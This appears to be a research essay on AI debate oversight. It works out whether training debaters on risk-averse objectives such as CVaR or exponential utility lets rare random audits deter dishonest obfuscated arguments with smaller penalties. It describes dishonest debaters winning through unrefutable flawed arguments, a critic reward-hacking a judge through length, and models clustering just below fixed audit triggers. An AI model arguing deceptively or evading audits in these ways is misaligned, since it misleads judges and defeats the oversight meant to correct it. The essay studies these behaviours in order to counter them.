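# Risk-averse training objectives or larger penalties: deterring dishonest AI debaters with rare audits

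## What are audits meant to deter, and why change the training objective?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle unaided. Two language models argue about an answer before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. A known weakness is that a debater can win with an argument that is wrong but too complicated for anyone to refute with reasonable effort. One remedy is to audit a small random sample of debates thoroughly and penalise proven dishonesty heavily. The rarer the audits, the larger the penalty has to be. An alternative is to keep the penalty the same and change the training objective so that rare bad outcomes get more weight than they would in a simple average.

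### Debate and the obfuscated argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game with one winner and one loser, in which two agents alternate brief statements and a human decides which of them was more truthful and useful. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires that no dishonest answer earn more than an honest one when both debaters play their best strategies.

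Debaters of this kind now exist. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one Gemini model as both the author of a mathematical solution and its critic, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times per debate and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so six votes for the author gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. But debaters trained by reinforcement learning learn whatever wins votes. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic grew long-winded and won almost every debate because the judge favored longer arguments.

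Word limits do not stop obfuscated arguments from winning votes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong, and the argument has so many steps that a search is unlikely to find it. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

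Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through this trick, but they also give a more general method. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or relying on many false premises that no one can identify. Honest arguments can be just as long and as dependent on every step, so the judge cannot simply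 distrust complexity.

How much checking it would take to expose the lie depends on how fragile the argument is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose the debater says two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misdescribed, so an opponent who randomly checks one of the papers said to support it has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. Now suppose the debater says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single misdescribed paper can overturn that majority, and one random check may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. If each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims of the same kind, three levels deep, the chances fall to one in 64 in the first case and one in 125,000 in the second.

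Recent protocols handle arguments that are stable under small errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which an honest debater can win with such an argument using about as much computation as the opponent. Li and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees for the same class of problems by letting the opponent win when an argument is too fragile. They also prove that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer questions if it treats human judgement as a black box. When a fragile argument matters, the supervisor can refuse to hear it or have it checked thoroughly.

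### The price of checking rarely

This report calls such a check an audit. Barnes and Christiano point out that a budget large enough to check every step would make the debate redundant, since both sides could write out their arguments in full and a checker could read them. If the budget covers only one debate in a hundred, audits cannot correct the other ninety-nine, so their value has to come from their effect on how the debater argues in the debates that no one checks.

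Rare audits can deter dishonesty only if the debater can't tell which debates the auditor will pick. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models under audits triggered by a fixed rule. They found a small excess of responses just below the trigger, which they interpreted as a first sign of evasion. Picking debates at random prevents this kind of evasion because there is no trigger to stay below.

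The required penalty follows from a short calculation. Let the return be the total reward that training assigns to one debate transcript, and set the return of a safe honest argument at zero. A dishonest argument earns an extra gain g when no audit catches it. With probability p, the audit rate, an audit takes place, finds the dishonesty and subtracts a penalty F. The dishonest argument therefore returns g with probability 1 − p and g − F with probability p. Its average return is

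(1 − p)g + p(g − F) = g − pF.

Honesty does better on average exactly when pF > g. If g = 1, F has to exceed 100 at an audit rate of p = 1%, and 1,000 at p = 0.1%.

Economists know this condition well. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use its mirror image, g > pF, to say when an offender who is indifferent to risk will offend. The modern treatment begins with Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would yield elsewhere. If the offence brings income Y and a conviction costs f, the expected utility is

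pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U converts income into utility. Now raise p by some percentage and lower f to compensate, so that pf stays the same. The offender's expected income does not change. If U is a straight line, which is what it means to be risk-neutral, the expected utility does not change either, and deterrence is the same. But policing costs money and a larger fine costs much less. On these assumptions the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction towards zero and the punishment as high as it needs to go.

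A larger penalty exactly offsets a proportionally lower chance of punishment only for someone who is risk-neutral. Compare a 1% chance of losing 100 with a 50% chance of losing 2. The expected loss is 1 in both cases. A risk-averse person regards losing 100 as more than fifty times as bad as losing 2, so the rare, severe penalty deters them more than the frequent, mild one. It deters a person who likes risk less. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally believe certainty of conviction matters more than severity of punishment. He concludes that, if they are right, offenders are on balance risk-lovers.

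A legislature can't choose offenders' attitudes to risk, but the designer of a training run can choose a risk-averse training objective. If such an objective gives more weight to rare, severe penalties, the same audits might deter dishonesty with a smaller penalty F.

There is also some evidence that the even trade between audit frequency and fine size fails in practice under ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained small language models against an imperfect reward model, varying the audit rate while holding the expected fine constant. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% increased the models' win rate before an independent judge by about 4 percentage points, and rare audits with large fines did barely better than no audits. Some of the advantage of frequent audits may come from better scoring, because an audit also replaces the flawed score with a better one. At a 20% audit rate, a fifth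 of the responses train on the better score before any fine applies. The fines also grew with the size of the fault, and the experiment involved no debate.

### How a penalty becomes behaviour

Becker's offender knows the odds and weighs them, but a debater in training need not even know that audits exist. Its behaviour is changed by a policy gradient, a training method that makes sampled outputs more or less likely according to the returns they received. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a common version in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average return from each response's return to get that response's advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable, with larger advantages in either direction producing larger changes.

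Suppose a debater writes eight arguments on one question, four honest with return 0 and four dishonest with return 1. The average return is 0.5, so each dishonest argument has an advantage of +0.5 and each honest one −0.5, and the update makes the debater a little more dishonest. Now suppose an audit catches one of the dishonest arguments and the penalty is F = 101. That argument's return drops to −100 and the group's average to about −12.1, which gives the caught argument an advantage of about −87.9. Each honest argument now has an advantage of about +12.1, so the update correctly reinforces it. But each of the three dishonest arguments that escaped has an advantage of about +13.1, so the update reinforces those even more.

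At a 1% audit rate, about 96% of groups like this one contain no caught argument, and each of these pushes the debater towards dishonesty. The remaining 4% have to outweigh them, and on average they barely do, since a dishonest argument has a mean return of −0.01 when F = 101.

Li and colleagues prove that when the algorithm only subtracts the group average, as above, the audit scheme affects the expected update only through pF, which is the probability of auditing a given cheating response multiplied by the change in reward that the audit brings. Ordinary training therefore behaves on average like Becker's risk-neutral offender, and this result requires no assumption about the debater's psychology.

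One problem with making F as large as the formula requires is scale. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, votes put each side's return between 0 and 1, so g = 1 corresponds to turning a certain defeat into a certain victory. Their penalty for a badly formatted response was −1. A penalty above 100 would dwarf everything else the training is meant to teach. A larger penalty also doesn't always have a larger effect, because many algorithms clip extreme values or divide advantages by the group's spread. This limits how strongly training can discourage a caught argument, however large F is.

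A designer may also not want to keep raising F. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a setting in which harsher punishments leave the auditor worse off even if no one offends. Its example is a hospital that polices access to patient records, where heavy fines create a climate of fear and reduce productivity. A debater has no morale to lose, but a very large F could still do harm by training away bold arguments that are made in good faith and win more than safe ones, but carry some chance that an auditor will find a fault. This is a conjecture, since the hospital model doesn't cover debaters.

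Suppose the designer caps the penalty at F = 20. With an audit probability of p = 1%, the expected penalty is 0.2, so a dishonest argument still gains 0.8 on average. The designer can run more audits or train the debater to maximise something other than its average reward.

### Two risk-averse objectives

The first alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the risk level. The return at the upper edge of this fraction is the threshold return, also called value at risk. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and lowering α restricts the average to worse outcomes.

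The second is exponential utility, which converts each return R into (1 − exp(−βR))/β and averages the results. β sets the degree of risk aversion. For small β the formula is close to R − βR²/2, so it approaches the ordinary average as β goes to zero. For larger β, the converted value falls steeply as losses grow, but levels off below 1/β as gains grow.

Consider two ways of arguing, each with five equally likely returns.

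| | Returns | Average | CVaR, α = 40% | Exponential utility, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −3, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.62 |
| Steady | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |

The risky way has the better average, so a risk-neutral objective favours it. The worst 40% of five outcomes are the worst two, which average −1.5 for the risky way (−3 and 0) and 0 for the steady way (0 and 0). CVaR therefore favours the steady way, as does exponential utility. (The last column is in units of utility, so its entries are comparable only with each other.) When α falls partway through an outcome, CVaR counts only part of that outcome. At α = 30%, for example, it counts all of the −3 and half of the 0 for the risky way, which gives a CVaR of −2.

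The two objectives respond differently to other changes in the returns. If the best risky return rises from 5 to 50, the average rises from 1 to 10, but CVaR does not change because the best return lies outside the worst 40%. Exponential utility rises only slightly, from −0.62 to −0.58. If instead the −3 in the original figures worsens to −6, the average falls from 1 to 0.4, CVaR falls from −1.5 to −3, and exponential utility falls from −0.62 to about −6.9. CVaR is a plain average of the returns below a cutoff, whereas exponential utility has no cutoff and falls more steeply as a loss grows.

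No published experiment appears to have trained a debater on either objective, so for now the case that either would make rare audits deter dishonesty rests on derivation and on results from other settings.

### An averse objective is not an averse model

"Risk-averse training" can refer to the training objective, where the designer scores the debater's returns by CVaR or exponential utility and computes the gradient from that score. It can also refer to the finished model's disposition to choose a safe option over a gamble.

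A debater can be trained on a risk-averse objective without being risk-averse in general, and the reverse is also possible. A debater trained on CVaR might abandon obfuscated arguments but still choose a coin flip for $120 over a sure $50. Its training made obfuscated arguments less likely but need not have taught it anything about gambles. Another model might have picked up a general caution from earlier training and then learn to debate under an ordinary, risk-neutral objective.

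The same function U can stand for the designer's scoring rule or the model's own preferences, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish a risk-averse objective from a risk-averse disposition. A risk-averse objective requires actual audits during training, because a penalty affects the gradient only when it is applied to a sampled argument. The debater does not need to understand the audit scheme. With a risk-averse disposition, announcing audits could in principle be enough to deter the model, as a speed camera deters drivers it has never photographed, but only if the model believes the announcement and cares about the penalty. Becker's theory concerns this second kind of deterrence. The proposal to train on CVaR or exponential utility uses his algebra for the first kind, and whether such training also produces a cautious model is a separate empirical question.

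## How much penalty does a CVaR objective save?

Ordinary training deters dishonesty only if the penalty exceeds g/p, or 100 in the running example of a gain of 1 and a 1% audit rate. CVaR lowers this threshold because debates in which an audit finds a lie are among the worst outcomes. Nobody appears to have published the size of the reduction for audited debates, so the results for debaters below are derived from the definition of CVaR, using the same simplified returns as the earlier penalty calculation.

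### The CVaR of always cheating

Suppose a debater is dishonest in every debate, with g = 1, F = 10, an audit rate of 1% and a risk level of α = 5%. Out of 1,000 debates, auditors catch 10, which return −9 each, and the other 990 return 1 each. The worst 5% are the 10 caught debates and 40 of the others, with an average return of (10 × −9 + 40 × 1)/50 = −1. A debater that is always honest scores 0, so CVaR favours honesty. The dishonest debater's average return over all debates is 0.9, so a risk-neutral objective favours cheating.

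The general formula follows in the same way. If p is at most α, the worst fraction α contains all the caught debates, with total probability p, and enough uncaught ones to make up the remaining α − p. The CVaR of always cheating is therefore

[p(g − F) + (α − p)g]/α = g − (p/α)F.

If p is larger than α, caught debates fill the whole of the worst fraction and the CVaR is g − F.

Honesty scores better when F > αg/p in the first case and when F > g in the second. With α = 5%, the penalty in the running example must exceed 5, compared with 100 under ordinary training. The table gives the threshold for F at other audit rates and risk levels, with g = 1.

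| Audit rate | Ordinary average | CVaR, α = 10% | CVaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation depends on counting exactly 40 of the 990 uncaught debates. It follows the definition of CVaR in Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, which counts only part of the outcomes that share the threshold return. A common shorthand instead averages all returns at or below the threshold, but the paper points out that this fails when many outcomes share the threshold value. For the debater that always cheats, the threshold is 1 and no return is higher, so the shorthand would give the ordinary average of 0.9 and the risk-averse objective would have no effect.

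*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR that makes it easier to see why the penalty falls by a factor of 1/α. CVaR is the lowest average return an adversary can bring about by multiplying the probability of any event by up to 1/α, while keeping the total probability at one. At α = 5% the multiplier is at most 20, so the adversary would raise the chance of an audit from 1% to 20%. For the choice between always and never cheating, a 1% audit rate under this objective is therefore as good as a 20% audit rate under ordinary training.

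The full multiplier applies only until p reaches α, because the adversary has then made an audit certain. Beyond that point, more audits don't make always cheating look worse. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, find the same pattern in a simpler case, a loss of 1 that occurs with probability τ. Its CVaR is τ/α until τ reaches α, and 1 after that.

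Shapiro and Li compare this with value at risk, which jumps from 0 to 1 at τ = α. Training the debater on value at risk alone would therefore give no deterrence from 1% audits at α = 5%, however large the penalty. They also show that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can move CVaR by any amount, if it puts a little weight on a bad enough outcome. This sensitivity makes CVaR useful for rare audits, though it is a weakness in statistics because a few faulty data points can ruin an estimate.

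As long as the audit rate p is no greater than α, however, p and the penalty still matter only through their product. At α = 5%, a 1% chance of losing 100 has the same CVaR as a 5% chance of losing 20, though Becker's risk-averse offender would fear the first more. A designer who cuts audits from 5% to 1% must therefore multiply the penalty by five to keep the same deterrence, just as under ordinary training. CVaR at 5% ranks always cheating against never cheating as ordinary training would with a penalty twenty times as large.

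CVaR reduces the required penalty by less when honest arguments sometimes lose. Suppose an honest argument wins half its debates, returning 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and an obfuscated argument always wins. Before penalties, dishonesty returns 0.5 more than honesty on average, so ordinary training needs a penalty above 50. Under CVaR at 5%, honest play scores 0 because the worst 5% of its debates are all losses. Always cheating scores 1 − F/5, where F is the penalty, so F must exceed 5. CVaR therefore reduces the required penalty by a factor of ten, compared with twenty when the honest argument carries no risk.

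### Removing the prize for winning big

If CVaR at 5% and a twentyfold penalty rank the two extremes in the same way, it is natural to ask how the two methods differ. A formula from finance answers this. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for investors who want to limit their losses, assuming for simplicity that losses vary continuously. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write it for returns, where higher is better:

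CVaR(R) = the largest value, over all b, of b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α.

Here b is a trial threshold, (b − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return R falls short of b, or zero if it does not, and E is the average over outcomes. The best trial threshold is the threshold return.

The debater that always cheats is a convenient test of the formula. With F = 10 and b = 1, uncaught lies have no shortfall and caught lies fall short by 10, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1. It gives −1.8 with b = 0 and −20 with b = 2. The largest value is −1, which agrees with the direct calculation.

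Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that an investor can search for the best portfolio and the best b together, without first working out the threshold. The same method lets the designer pick b and then train for the debater with the smallest average shortfall below it. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that this second step is ordinary risk-neutral training with a modified reward. The shortfall of a return R below b is b − min(R, b), so minimizing the average shortfall is the same as maximizing the average of min(R, b). The designer therefore lowers every return above b to b and trains on the average as usual.

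Suppose returns are capped at b = 0, the honest return. An uncaught lie then returns 0 instead of 1, while a caught lie still returns −9. The average capped return of cheating is −0.09, so cheating does worse than honesty. Without the cap, an uncaught lie would still return 1, and the penalty would have to lower the return of a caught lie from −9 to below −99 to make cheating worse than honesty on average.

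*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) states the connection formally in Proposition 4.1. A policy is the rule that determines how likely the debater is to produce each argument. Let π* be a policy with the best possible CVaR, and let C be its threshold return. Then any policy that maximises the average of min(R, C) also has the best possible CVaR.

The proof divides each policy's outcomes into the worst fraction α and the rest. The worst fraction contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR to the capped average. The rest contributes at most (1 − α)C, because no capped return exceeds C. The policy π* reaches both limits, so any other policy that maximises the capped average must reach both too. A policy that reaches the limit on the worst fraction has the best possible CVaR.

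With F = 10, the policy with the best CVaR is complete honesty. Its threshold return is 0, so the proposition applies with a cap of 0. With F = 3, always cheating scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which beats honesty. Its threshold return is 1, so the proposition's cap is also 1, which changes nothing. A designer could impose a cap of 0 anyway, and capped training would still favour honesty, since cheating would average −0.02. But this would correspond to CVaR training at a risk level below 3% rather than 5%.

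### Why the starting point matters

Proposition 4.1 identifies the best policy, but a policy gradient changes the debater in small steps and may never reach it. Most debaters in training are honest in some debates and dishonest in others. Let q be the share of debates in which the debater is dishonest. The table shows how three objectives change as q rises, again with g = 1, F = 10, p = 1% and α = 5%.

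| Share dishonest (q) | Average return | CVaR, α = 5% | Average return, capped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.90 | −0.045 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −1.62 | −0.081 |
| about 96% | 0.86 | −1.73 | −0.086 |
| 98% | 0.88 | −1.36 | −0.088 |
| 100% | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.090 |

The average return keeps rising as the share of dishonest debates grows, so ordinary training leads to complete dishonesty from any starting point. CVaR falls until about 96% of debates are dishonest and then rises. Its gradient therefore takes a debater that starts at 90% towards 0%, but takes one that starts at 98% to 100%. There the debater stays, with a score of −1, although complete honesty would score 0.

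This is because uncaught lies are too successful to be among the worst 5% of debates. If half of the arguments are dishonest, 1,000 debates include 5 caught lies and 500 honest arguments, so the worst 50 are the 5 caught lies and 45 honest arguments. Replacing an honest argument with a dishonest one cannot raise the average of the worst 50, and lowers it if an audit catches the lie.

When 98% of arguments are dishonest, only 20 are honest. The worst 50 debates are about 10 caught lies, all 20 honest arguments and about 20 uncaught lies. The honest arguments are now among the worst outcomes because nearly all the others earn more. Replacing an honest argument with a dishonest one therefore almost always changes a return of 0 in the worst 50 to a 1.

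The two parts of the curve have simple formulas. As long as q is at most (1 − α)/(1 − p), which is about 96% here, the CVaR is

−qp(F − g)/α,

and it falls as q rises whenever F > g. Beyond this turning point it is

g − [(1 − q)g + qpF]/α.

In this region, the CVaR changes with q at the rate (g − pF)/α, which is the slope of the ordinary average divided by α. The CVaR objective therefore favours honesty here only if pF > g, the same condition as for the ordinary average.

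In the running example, a debater below the turning point moves towards honesty if the penalty exceeds 1. Complete honesty scores better than complete dishonesty if the penalty exceeds 5. But a debater above the turning point moves towards honesty only if the penalty exceeds 100, and CVaR does not reduce the penalty needed for that debater. The dependence on the starting point can also help the designer. With F = 3, a debater that starts out mostly honest moves towards complete honesty, even though complete dishonesty has a higher CVaR.

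The same pattern appears in the weights that training gives to individual arguments. The usual CVaR policy gradient, which Luo and Delage describe, gives each argument in the worst fraction α a weight equal to its return minus the threshold return, and gives all other arguments zero. At a 98% share, the threshold return is 1, so an honest argument gets a weight of −1. A caught lie gets −10, but auditors catch only one lie in a hundred, so the average lie gets −0.1. Training therefore discourages the average honest argument ten times as strongly as the average lie. At a 90% share, the threshold return is 0, so honest arguments get a weight of 0 and the average lie gets −0.09.

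CVaR typically produces a curve that sags in the middle. For any fixed b, the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is an average plus a constant, so it traces a straight line as q changes. CVaR is the highest of these lines at each q, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards. Shapiro and Li make the same argument for losses, with the signs reversed. The curve therefore peaks at its ends, which here are complete honesty and complete dishonesty, and gradient ascent climbs towards the lower peak if it starts on that side of the dip.

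Investors do not usually face this problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the CVaR of a portfolio's losses has no misleading local optimum when the loss is a convex function of the holdings, as it is for an ordinary mix of assets. An investor who puts half the money in shares and half in bonds earns the average of the two returns every month, so a gain on one may offset a loss on the other. But a debater that cheats half the time makes an honest argument in one debate and a dishonest one in the next, so nothing offsets the penalty in the debate where an audit catches it.

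Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) report a similar dependence on the starting point in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*. In their example, one option always gives a loss of 0.5, and the other gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. For a range of risk levels, training can settle on always choosing the first option or always choosing the second, depending on the starting mix. They find a single point where training settles, which is also the best one, only at α = 100%, the ordinary average.

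Their example also shows how a gradient can vanish. At α = 10%, once the learner picks the risky option more than one time in eight, every outcome in the worst 10% has a cost of 1. Picking it slightly less often would leave the worst 10% unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

The same thing can happen to a debater when audits are more frequent than the risk level. With p = 10% and α = 5%, caught lies fill the worst 5% of outcomes when the debater cheats in more than half its debates. Above that share, its CVaR is g − F however often it cheats, so the gradient is zero. At p = 5%, the gradient would still point towards honesty. Doubling the audit rate therefore removes this debater's incentive to improve, although it strengthens the incentive for a debater that cheats less often.

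In this simple model, setting α equal to p avoids both problems. The CVaR is then −q(F − g), which falls steadily from complete honesty to complete dishonesty as long as the penalty exceeds g. But at a 1% audit rate, each update would rest on the worst 1% of debates, which makes the gradient noisy. In practice, ordinary defeats could also displace caught lies from that 1%.

At α = 5%, the trap holds only a debater that is honest in fewer than about one in 25 of the debates that training compares with one another. If training computes CVaR separately for each question, from a group of arguments that the debater writes on it, a debater that is honest on most questions could still fall into the trap on one where it has settled on an obfuscated argument. How often this would happen is unknown.

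### Fixing the cap at the honest return

The trap exists because the objective caps returns at a threshold return that changes with the debater's behaviour. The threshold is 0 for a mostly honest debater, so the cap removes the whole gain from an uncaught lie. Once the debater is above the turning point, the threshold is 1 and the cap removes none of that gain.

A designer can remove the trap by fixing the cap at the honest return. The average capped return is then −qp(F − g). It falls by the same amount with every step towards dishonesty, as the last column of the table shows, so the gradient points towards honesty from any starting point. This holds for any penalty above g and any audit rate above zero. In the running example, the penalty has to exceed 1, whereas CVaR requires 5 for complete honesty to be the better policy.

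The algorithm published by Mead and colleagues gradually moves the cap towards the current policy's threshold return, subject to a minimum, rather than fixing the cap in this way. They show that the CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum because it is never higher than the best policy's threshold return. The honest return of 0 therefore qualifies, but the cap can still rise above it. If the debater is dishonest in 98% of debates, its threshold return is 1, and the cap drifts towards 1 unless the debater becomes more honest first.

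Setting a fixed cap requires the designer to know what a safe honest argument would earn, and the margin for error is small. If the cap is c, somewhat above the honest return of 0, an uncaught lie returns c and cheating averages (1 − p)c + p(g − F). With F = 10 and p = 1%, this is negative only if c is below about 0.09. A cap of 0.1 would make cheating profitable again, and the gradient would lead to complete dishonesty from any starting point, as it does under ordinary training.

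A cap that is too low does less harm. At c = −4, honest arguments and uncaught lies both return −4, and caught lies return −9. Cheating still returns less than honesty on average, but the gap is 0.05 instead of the 0.09 under the correct cap. Arguments that would earn more than −4 also get the same return as those that earn exactly −4, so the debater has no incentive to improve beyond that point.

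Honest returns in real debates vary from question to question, so a single cap will be too high for some. Suppose returns are shares of the judge's votes, and an honest argument earns 0.75 on an easy question and 0.5 on a hard one, while an obfuscated argument earns 1 on either. A cap of 0.75 suits the easy question, but on the hard one an uncaught obfuscated argument still earns 0.25 more than an honest one, so with 1% audits the penalty has to exceed about 25. With a cap of 0.5, a penalty above 0.5 would be enough on the hard question, but on the easy question the debater would have no reason to prefer an honest argument that wins three quarters of the votes to one that wins half.

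## How much penalty does an exponential utility save?

CVaR reduces the required penalty by a factor of at most 1/α, however rare audits are. Under exponential utility, the other risk-averse objective, the factor grows as audits become rarer. In the running example, with a gain of 1 and a 1% audit rate, exponential utility with β = 1 requires a penalty of 5.15, while ordinary training requires 100. Much of this saving comes from a change of units, though, because exponential utility amounts to ordinary training on a reward that contains a far larger penalty.

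### The condition for deterrence

A safe honest argument has a utility of 0. With the same returns as in the earlier calculations, a dishonest one has an average utility of

[1 − (1 − p)exp(−βg) − p·exp(−β(g − F))]/β.

This is negative, and honesty is the better choice, exactly when

p(exp(βF) − 1) > exp(βg) − 1.

For very small β, exp(βF) − 1 is close to βF and exp(βg) − 1 is close to βg, so the condition reduces to pF > g. For larger β, F must exceed ln(1 + (exp(βg) − 1)/p)/β. The table gives this threshold for g = 1.

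| Audit rate | Ordinary average | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46.65 | 12.95 | 7.45 | 4.38 |
| 1% | 100 | 24.44 | 8.38 | 5.15 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 20 | 11.33 | 5.27 | 3.57 | 2.43 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.19 | 4.03 | 2.90 | 2.09 |

Cutting the audit rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the ordinary penalty threshold by ten. With exponential utility at β = 1, the same cut adds only 2.3 to the threshold. If 1% of debates are audited, a designer who caps the penalty at 20 needs a β of about 0.14, and one who caps it at 2 needs a β of about 4.6. If the penalty is no larger than the gain from lying, no β deters lying, because even a caught lie returns at least as much as honesty.

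As with CVaR, the penalty falls by a smaller factor when honest arguments sometimes lose. For the honest argument that wins half its debates, the threshold at β = 1 is about 4.5, compared with 50 under ordinary training. This is a reduction by a factor of about eleven, compared with nineteen when the honest argument carries no risk.

This condition is an old one in the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow's *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (a 1989 working paper, published in a journal in 1992) uses the same equation to find the offender who is indifferent between offending and complying. In his example, with β = 0.1 and a fine of 13, a 3.94% chance of punishment is enough to deter someone who would gain 1. Deterring a risk-neutral offender would take a 7.7% chance. Kaplow adds that at β = 0.3, a chance below 0.75% would be enough.

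### A larger penalty under another name

Each transcript has a single return, so the designer can maximise exponential utility by converting each return to its utility and training on the average as usual. At β = 1 and F = 10, this changes the value of an uncaught lie from 1 to 0.63 and of a caught lie from −9 to about −8,100, while an honest argument stays at 0. At β = 0.5, an uncaught lie is worth 0.79 and a caught one about −178.

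The next table shows how this affects the break-even penalties at a 1% audit rate. The last column is the difference between the transformed returns of an uncaught and a caught lie.

| Objective | Penalty the designer sets | Gain after transformation | Penalty after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.38 | 0.79 | 79 |
| β = 1 | 5.15 | 0.63 | 63 |
| β = 2 | 3.23 | 0.43 | 43 |

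In every row the transformed penalty is 100 times the transformed gain, because the last step is ordinary training, which needs that ratio at a 1% audit rate. A designer could write these numbers directly into the reward without using risk aversion.

Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) make the same observation in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, where they describe the policy gradient as a risk-neutral gradient on an exponentially transformed reward. Standard training algorithms therefore work unmodified. Strictly, the paper's objective is the certainty equivalent, −ln(E[exp(−βR)])/β, which is the guaranteed return with the same utility as the gamble. It ranks debaters in the same order as average utility.

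The equivalence gives exponential utility an advantage over CVaR. If the debater is dishonest in a share q of its debates, its average utility is q times the utility of always cheating. Average utility is therefore linear in q, so when the condition holds, every step towards honesty raises the objective. Exponential utility would move a debater that starts out dishonest in 98% of its debates towards honesty, while CVaR at 5% would push it to complete dishonesty.

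But if the training algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the exponential has almost no effect. In the earlier group of four honest and four dishonest arguments with one caught lie, now with F = 10, the transformation at β = 1 multiplies the penalty by about 800 but changes the caught lie's advantage by only 1%, from −2.62 to −2.65. In the 96% of groups with this mix that have no caught lie, each dishonest argument gets +1 and each honest one −1, with or without the transformation. Those groups easily outweigh the rest, so training rewards dishonesty however large β is. The exponential can have an effect at this audit rate only if the designer leaves out that division.

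### Changing outcomes or changing probabilities

CVaR in effect makes bad outcomes more likely, while exponential utility changes the returns instead. This difference matters when a designer chooses between more audits and a larger penalty. In every row below, the debater always cheats with g = 1, and the expected penalty is 0.1.

| Audit rate | Penalty | Average return | CVaR, α = 5% | Certainty equivalent, β = 1 |
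|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 5 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.37 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.9 | −1 | −4.40 |

The frequent, mild penalty and the rare, severe one give the same average return and the same CVaR, but under exponential utility the mild one fails to deter and the severe one deters strongly. At β = 1, doubling the audit rate deters about as much as adding 0.7 to the penalty. Under average return or CVaR, it deters as much as doubling the penalty.

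Exponential utility is a poor choice for a designer who audits often and wants mild penalties. With 5% audits, CVaR at 5% needs a penalty above 1, while exponential utility needs 3.57 at β = 1 and 2.43 at β = 2. Exponential utility is most useful to a designer who can already impose a fairly large penalty, because each further unit of penalty lowers the debater's utility more than the last.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, show that optimising exponential utility amounts to learning in a distorted world, where each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(−βR) and then rescaled so that the total is one. For the debater that always cheats at β = 1, this raises the chance of an audit from 1% to about 7% if the penalty is 2, and to over 99% if the penalty is 10. CVaR at 5% raises it to 20% for both penalties, because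 its multiplier depends on where an outcome ranks rather than on how bad it is.

A simpler objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance would miss most of this effect. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives the standard approximation for small β as the average return minus β/2 times the variance. With 1% audits and F = 10, the variance of always cheating is 0.99, so at β = 1 the approximation gives about 0.4 and favours cheating. The exact value is −4.40, because nearly all the deterrence comes from the higher-order terms that the approximation drops.

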